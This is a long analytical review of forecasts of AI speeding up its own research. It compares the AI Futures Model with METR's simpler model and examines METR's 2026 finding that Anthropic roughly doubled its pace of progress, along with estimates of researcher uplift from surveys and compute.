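Real observers have a much harder task. They see papers, product releases and counts of activity, and they don't know the starting rate. In mid-August 2026, for example, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of running time by its AI agents for every human workday, but this doesn't measure how much useful research the agents did. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. That would help because observers could see each cycle getting shorter before the full effect on AI's abilities appeared.

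### Naam's sceptical case and the answers to it

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam doubts that self-improving AI will soon lead to an intelligence explosion. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, summarises it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) as an argument that an explosion is not imminent. Naam's figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work also support caution, because AI completes far shorter tasks there than METR's trend would suggest.

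In the models that produce a software intelligence explosion, acceleration becomes self-sustaining only when AI does nearly all of the research, and that hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The lack of an explosion so far is therefore weak evidence against one later. The short tasks in Naam's data are stronger evidence, because they suggest AI may take longer to automate the rest of the research than METR's trend implies.

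In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably and that its rapid gains on work that computers can check will carry over to the rest of that research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at ordinary jobs. Researchers also have to learn from months of failed experiments, so Patel's conclusion holds only if AI research depends less on such learning than other jobs do, or if AI acquires the ability soon.

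Smith now doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. There is good reason to agree even if Naam is right about the near future because, as Ord notes, a one-time tenfold speedup in research from AI would still give us a decade of progress every year.

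## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model

The growth equation for AI software treats research as a single kind of work. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model divides it into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It then simulates AI taking over both while the company's stock of chips keeps growing. Lifland and Kokotajlo each run the model with their own inputs and get different forecasts. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a much smaller model based on it, and comparing the two helps show which assumptions matter.

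### How the model works

Effective compute drives the simulation. As it grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, until it can do all of them and becomes an Automated Coder (AC). To estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, the AI Futures Project extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon the forecaster thinks an AC would have.

Two things limit how much automated coding speeds up research. Coders working in parallel get in one another's way, so the model assumes that 100 times as many coders would make coding only about ten times as fast. Experiments also need chips, which extra coding can only partly replace. Even unlimited coding would therefore speed up research by only a limited factor. The forecasters are very unsure how large that factor is, with a 90% range from 2 to about 200.

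After the AC, most of the acceleration comes from research taste. In Lifland's December inputs, a top researcher's taste is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's, so each experiment the top researcher chooses is worth 3.7 times as much. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. This makes little difference while AI is better than only the weakest researchers, but a big difference once it is better than most.

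The model combines these effects in a version of the growth equation:

dS/dt = T × X × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, T is the company's research taste, X is how quickly it runs experiments, and β, as before, sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A higher S raises effective compute, which improves both T and X.

| Stage | What AI takes over | How this speeds up progress | Main limit |
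|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the AC | Coding | The company can run experiments sooner | Coding tasks AI can't do yet |
| AC to Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Each experiment teaches more | Chips, and how good AI's taste is |
| After the SAR | Nothing more, as AI already does all the research | AI's taste keeps improving beyond the best person's | Ideas getting harder to find |

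Only some of the inputs rest on data. METR's measurements provide the time-horizon trend, and the forecasters use the speed at which AI has crossed the human range at other tasks to estimate how fast taste improves. The horizon an AC needs is a judgement, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years while Lifland required about 125 years. The forecasters also rely largely on judgement to decide whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

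### From the AC to superintelligence

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually happen when better taste is enough to keep research accelerating, without more chips or better coding. This requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, taste improves too slowly, because each doubling of software efficiency makes AI's taste about 19% better but further progress about 24% harder. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

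Lifland's inputs are uncertain, so the simulations varied. Taste alone kept research accelerating in 38% of them. In the others, AI could still reach superintelligence as the company added chips, but this often took years. Overall, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three, with a median of about five years. Lifland's own estimates, 30% and 60%, are higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. He also thinks companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

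The model's treatment of taste is hard to test above the human range. The model assumes that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about the same factor, until AI approaches an upper limit. Under this assumption, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments roughly 50 times as valuable. A survey of 12 people suggests that the factor is fairly constant between the median researcher and the best, but it provides no evidence beyond that range.

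One reader also objected to treating taste as a general ability that rises with effective compute. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running largely by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. If AI learns taste the same way, a shortage of chips would slow progress both by limiting the number of experiments and by limiting what AI learns about choosing them. The model includes only the first effect, so it may overestimate the speed of takeoff.

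### Five years later, then earlier again

With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating horizons, AI 2027's model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project gives a rough breakdown of the five-year difference.

| Change | Years added |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all coding | 2 |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 |
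| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 |
| Counting experiment compute as a limit on research | 1 |

Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model, not from disappointing results in AI. The largest correction was to allow for diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that doubled the speed of research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, even if new ideas became much harder to find.

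A slowdown in chips could cause a much longer delay than the one year in the table. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes from the 2019–2025 record that horizons grow in proportion to compute. If so, and if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI would reach a one-month 80% horizon seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. But compute and horizons both grew steadily over that period, so it's unclear from that record alone how much horizon growth would slow if compute growth did. The paper's experimental evidence is limited, and AI that speeds up research could make up for some of the missing compute.

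By spring 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. Both had assumed that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required for the AC from three years to one.

The table shows how much each change matters, using a simple calculation that leaves out the rest of the model. The calculation starts from an 80% horizon of one hour, about what Opus 4.5 had in November 2025, and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

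| First doubling time | Horizon needed | Wait with steady doublings | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 5.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 4 months | 3 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 months | 1 year | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 5.5 months | 125 years | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |

Kokotajlo's two changes together shorten the wait by about two years if doublings are steady and one year if they accelerate. The doubling time matters more than the required horizon, and the choice between steady and accelerating doublings matters more than either, especially for someone who requires a very long horizon. Kwa found that this one input could move the model's date for the AC from 2028 to 2049.

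In December, Kokotajlo thought the fast doublings would more likely than not slow down within the next year or two. He attributed them largely to companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a low base, which they couldn't keep doing once it took up most of their training compute. As of November 2026, METR's time horizons did not show a slowdown.

### Must the horizon become infinite?

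A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's post disputed the argument that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. The physicist argued that an engineer might spend the equivalent of ten years of a career on software, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year projects is already superhuman. Its horizon could keep growing exponentially to 100 or 1,000 years without becoming infinite.

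Kokotajlo's reply uses a simple model in which AI starts a task ahead of a person but then makes slower progress. Suppose AI starts 10 points ahead and gains 1 point an hour while the person gains 2. The person catches up after 10 hours, so the AI's horizon is 10 hours. If AI improves to 1.5 points an hour, the horizon is 20 hours, and at 1.9 it is 100. At 2 points an hour the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite even though AI has improved only slightly. The physicist objected that progress on real tasks levels off, but Kokotajlo said the same thing happens with curves that level off.

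This is a good reason to expect horizons to shoot up at some point, but not by any particular date. Kokotajlo also accepts that a forecaster could reasonably assume steady doublings and require a much shorter horizon. In the table, steady four-month doublings take about as long to reach a one-year horizon as accelerating 5.5-month doublings take to reach 125 years, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

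Another reader objected that if the horizon becomes infinite when AI passes people on very long tasks, its acceleration may come from how it is defined and not from faster AI progress. In that case, the acceleration shouldn't make the forecast for the AC earlier unless it also shows that AI needs less effective compute to replace coders. One of the forecasters replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. That is reasonable once AI has such a horizon, but it doesn't help predict when AI will reach it.

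Another objection is that METR gave most models in its original study only basic tools. With better tools, AI might split a large project into smaller tasks and check each result, so an AC could need a shorter horizon than the forecasters assume. The team accepted that this could justify lowering the required horizon a little, but noted that METR had since compared its basic tools with others and become more confident in its measurements.

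### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

By August the team had come to see the time-horizon method as having "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of estimating when the AC would arrive. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals:

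months until the AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. The other rows of the table change one estimate at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at the AC | Date of the AC |
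|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | May 2030 |

The forecast date depends little on the uplift required at the AC, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20, as the full model does in its median case, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees estimated an average uplift of 4.

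The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys. Employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for researchers who think growth is slower. If employees always report twice the true gain, the doubling time is still right, because the error affects both surveys equally. The doubling time would be too short if they exaggerated more in the later survey.

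The revenue method extrapolates the relationship between the leading AI developer's annual revenue and AI capabilities, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The team expects revenue growth to slow and uses a current rate of five to seven times a year. They then have to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC.

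This is the weakest of the three methods, because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, but it does measure what people will pay for. In December the team had tried a cruder version for the whole industry, starting from revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in about six years, at the end of 2031, though no industry has ever sustained such growth for long enough to reach that size.

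With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave similar dates. This is some reason for more confidence, as he said, but the methods aren't independent, because he chose the inputs for all three and they use the same model of how effective compute grows. The team acknowledges that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced the choice of inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at results before choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift method's results before setting his.

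The final forecasts combine the three methods with each forecaster's own adjustments. They assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of the AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

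Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift calculation, mainly because the full model lets AI speed up its own development. The three forecasters nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by 40 years on the latest. As in December, Lifland adds time for factors outside the model. Halstead also suspects that uplift could slow if AI becomes more skilled without becoming more trustworthy, because engineers would still have to check its work.

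Takeoff is also somewhat slower in the August version. Earlier versions let a company benefit from better algorithms without training a new model. Adding this training step reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff.

### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight, and Kwa built and wrote it up in about 15 hours. It doesn't use time horizons at all. Instead it starts from a guess about how much of AI research AI can already do. Software improves according to

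dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks AI does, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does 90% of tasks, each of the rest gets ten times as many people. The AI's own labour doesn't appear in the equation, because Kwa assumes that people are always slower and therefore set the pace.

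The automated share rises with effective compute, C × S, along an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation advances. Kwa guesses that going from 50% to 73% of the tasks takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Multiplying effective compute by the same factor again raises the share to 88%, and doing so once more raises it to 95%.

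The midpoints of Kwa's ranges give a rough forecast by hand. If AI did 37.5% of tasks in January 2026, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that constant rate, AI would do 99% of tasks after 5.7 years, in September 2031. The note gives the simulation's median date as both the middle and the end of 2032. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

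METR describes three of the assumptions as deliberately conservative: that the time horizon doesn't accelerate by itself, that AI never does quite all of the research, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for slow work on the others. Another assumption, that labour and compute combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, makes modelled progress faster.

| Question | AI Futures Model | METR's model | Effect on METR's forecast |
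|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI eventually do all the coding? | Yes | No, it only gets closer | Later |
| Can easy tasks make up for hard ones? | Slightly | No | Later |
| Does AI's research taste speed up progress separately? | Yes | No | Later |
| Can time horizons accelerate by themselves? | Yes | Not used | Later |
| Can labour fully make up for a lack of chips? | No | Yes | Earlier |

The two models also forecast different things. METR's 99% covers all AI research, so its date is more comparable to a SAR date than to an AC date. Kokotajlo's December inputs gave a SAR in 2030, only about two years before METR's median, so removing most of the detail and assuming less about acceleration changed the date fairly little.

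This agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs had come from new data. Kwa took most of them from other forecasting models and from asking around. Testing the model on earlier years wouldn't help much, because AI did little of the research before 2025.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the automation curve. One reader removed all algorithmic progress from the model and found that growing compute alone still brought automation to 99% by 2045. Letting a shortage of chips slow research, a constraint many economists consider crucial, added only about two years. Kwa agreed that the curve is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. If the last few tasks are much harder than the curve implies, AI could do most research soon and still take many years to reach 99%.

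Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That conclusion is too strong because it depends heavily on one unmeasured curve. A forecaster from the AI Futures team found the model "implausibly confident" about 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that their overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

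### Why the simpler model can't describe takeoff

In METR's model, people always do some of the research, which keeps the feedback weak. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people. But extra labour has strongly diminishing returns, so with α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, research goes only 2.6 times as fast. Growth in compute speeds up research more than automation does.

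Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 700-fold increase in effective compute, or about two and a half years at 13-fold a year. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI finishes automating coding at a definite level of effective compute. It can then automate the choice of experiments, and the pace of progress no longer depends on people.

METR's model can't be used to estimate how long AI would take to get from a SAR to superintelligence, because it includes neither a SAR that replaces everyone nor research taste that improves beyond the best person's. The model's assumptions make its software grow more slowly than exponentially, so this result isn't evidence against a fast takeoff. METR says that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

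The simpler model shows that a very large increase in research output doesn't require a software intelligence explosion. In most runs, research output grows at least 300-fold by 2035 even though people still do a small part of the work, as long as compute keeps growing and AI keeps taking over tasks at about the assumed rate.

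## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

The forecasting models in the last few sections need a figure for how much AI already speeds up AI research. Until late 2026, forecasters had to guess this figure or take it from surveys. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment made inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

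### The measurement

METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

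The interval applies to one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and the competitors' scores could be distorting the comparison. If the first explanation is right, the true figure is closer to 1.4, but public evidence doesn't show which one is.

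The measurement also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that these models make it hard to argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at the old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

A doubling on this index reflects progress on only some of what AI can do. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and METR is unsure how far progress on them carries over to messier work. Anthropic's models are also nearing full marks on more and more of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer hard questions that can distinguish the newest models.

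### AI's share and the missing evidence

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is very uncertain. The estimate applies only to the current acceleration, and METR thinks other factors helped progress speed up in late 2025.

Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

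This speed-up is for people working with AI. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon.

Anthropic's redactions make AI's 80% share much harder to check than the measured growth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need exactly these data to verify AI's share. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. This is plausible, since a record of what made research faster would be useful to them.

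Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Its result is somewhat more believable because, as Mowshowitz notes, its team had not expected much acceleration. Greenblatt, whose formula for converting labour uplift into overall progress appears throughout this debate, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

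METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The published version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate only slightly under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

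The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below 2. A rule that changes what a company must do at exactly 2 needs a more precise measurement.

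### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by well over a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates the researcher speedup in three steps.

The first step separates software from chips. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, so software had to supply all the acceleration. If software normally provides two-thirds of progress, doubling the total requires software progress to go

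(2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5

times as fast. If it provides half, the answer is 3. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally and combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, and that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. The speed of software progress then rises with the square root of labour uplift, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

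The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic hires people no faster than before, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by autumn 2026 is about 10, but says substantially more or less is plausible.

To see how large this last adjustment can be, suppose that software normally improves threefold a year and has been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is now about 2.3 times as good as it would have been on the old trend. In Lifland's inputs to the AI Futures Model, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress 24% harder, so progress is now about 29% harder than on trend. To make up for this, labour uplift has to rise by a factor of 1.29², or 1.67, from 6.25 to about 10. After a full year at the faster pace, it would have to be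 about 17.

The answer is just as sensitive to the second step. In the Redwood Research model, Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, but considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table uses Greenblatt's assumption that software provides two-thirds of progress and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| How much faster AI makes overall progress | Uplift needed, labour exponent 0.7 | Uplift needed, exponent 0.55 | Uplift needed, exponent 0.3 |
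|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 times | 2.8 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 2 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |

A labour uplift of 10 is therefore one reasonable reading of METR's finding, but so is an uplift of 3. In every column, as Cotra argues in general, labour uplift has to be larger than the acceleration it causes, and often several times larger. The arithmetic can't establish whether Anthropic's researchers are ten times as fast, because it is based on the assumption that AI's help produced the acceleration.

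### Did experiment compute grow faster too?

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. This assumption is one of several reasons why Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, became less comfortable with them over the following weeks. METR ruled out *training* compute as the cause of the faster progress, but not experiment compute.

If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, and its researchers were no faster, Greenblatt's formula makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Since software provides two-thirds of all progress, overall progress would be

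2/3 × 1.37 + 1/3 = 1.24

times as fast without any help from AI.

Tadepalli thinks this extra growth is very likely. When AI lets researchers write and launch experiments faster, each chip for running them becomes more valuable, so a sensible company moves chips to experiments. It would be odd for Anthropic not to give its researchers more chips if they became drastically more productive.

Even a moderate rise in experiment compute above trend greatly lowers the uplift that METR's figure implies. On Greenblatt's constants, Anthropic would need an uplift of about 4.7 to reach 1.9 times the old pace through labour alone. With twice the trend level of experiment compute, it would need only 2.7. If experiment compute had risen by the same factor as uplift, a factor of 2.4 for each would be enough.

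In a second post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this case of equal growth to divide the credit. If labour and experiment compute have both grown by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%, matching their exponents. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI and 20% to other causes. Dividing the 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's help to researchers and 36% to the extra experiments.

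One objection is that Anthropic may have added fewer chips for experiments than the calculation assumes, because chips get more expensive as a company wants more of them and has to buy them or take them from training and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), Tadepalli accepts that the cost probably does rise but calculates that it would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute to bring AI's share back to 80%. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips, but to bring the share back to 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. That seems unlikely for a decision that AI companies care about so much.

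Public spending figures don't resolve this. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But fourfold growth every year is a steady trend. The total also includes the chips that serve customers, so it doesn't show the relevant change, a rise in the share going to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. A few years of such figures would show how much of the acceleration came from experiments.

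Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, then in one sense AI caused the whole acceleration, and METR may have been counting it that way. The distinction between faster researchers and more chips still matters for a forecast, because labour uplift can keep growing as AI improves, while a company that has been moving chips into experiments from other uses will run out of chips to move. After that, its compute for experiments can grow only as fast as its total supply.

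### What Anthropic would give up

Tadepalli also tests the high uplift figures by asking what they imply about a company's choices. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree in either case.

The 98% seems extreme because extra people are a poor substitute for faster ones. The figure matches an assumption that four times as many staff do only twice as much useful work in a day. On that assumption, making staff seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 (7²) times as many, and a company that kept only 1 in 49 would lose 98% of its staff.

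OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same assumption about staff, having 1/0.6 (about 1.67) times as many people is equivalent to an uplift of √1.67, or 1.29. The compute answer gives 1.34 with Greenblatt's constants. Both answers therefore suggest an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast.

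This is good evidence against an uplift of 7 or 12 at OpenAI, but there are two reasons not to apply 1.3 directly to Anthropic. The researchers work for a different company with different models, and they compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, rather than with no AI. METR's baseline is the pace before October 2025, when AI was already helping a little, so the comparison with GPT-5.2 misses some of the gain over that baseline, but probably not most of it.

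If Anthropic's researchers had an uplift of 1.3 and twice the trend level of experiment compute, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. That happens to equal METR's figure for all developers together but is below the 95% interval for Anthropic alone. A sceptic would still need a larger uplift or a much larger shift of chips to explain the figure of 1.9.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

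Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they picked emoji to show how many times faster the newest model made them. By October 2026, the answer had reached 12 times. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of about 10. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Self-reported speedups should be treated with caution. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa notes that some of that error came from inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience. But the developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work.

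People may also answer a different question from the one a forecaster cares about. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast at their tasks. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The answers differ because people take on jobs they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, a researcher might have AI quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project didn't really need one.

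Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR looked at each case and was confident that the two respondents whose public output it could see were overstating their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

The form of the question can also push answers up. Tadepalli spent eight hours writing a review of METR's findings that would have taken a working week without AI, a fivefold gain. Most work isn't like that one burst of writing, but it would still be tempting to report 5 in a survey. Tadepalli also suspects that people who report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing.

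Surveys can mislead in the other direction too. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that AI was far from automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence of that.

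The table uses Greenblatt's formula to convert several estimates into overall progress. It keeps experiment compute on trend and leaves out the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

| Estimate | Labour uplift | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 times as fast |
| Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output, second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5 | 1.4 |
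| METR's survey of technical workers, questions about value, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI researchers' trade-offs | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Kwa's estimate is the most useful of these for Anthropic because it is based on the eightfold increase in code rather than on anyone's impression. Its weakness is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. If the middle of that range applies to Anthropic, its real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out AI's help with anything except code, and Anthropic has had better models since.

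An uplift of 2.5 in the spring could have grown to 3 or 4 by October. Together with a moderate increase in experiment compute, that would be enough to explain METR's 1.9. The uplift didn't need to be 12, though it could have been if ideas have become much harder to find.

### Measuring uplift without asking

Experiments avoid the problem of self-reports, but they are getting difficult to run. METR (2026) found in its later study that more and more developers refuse to do tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

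In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR tried to avoid this problem by giving every participant some AI. It randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

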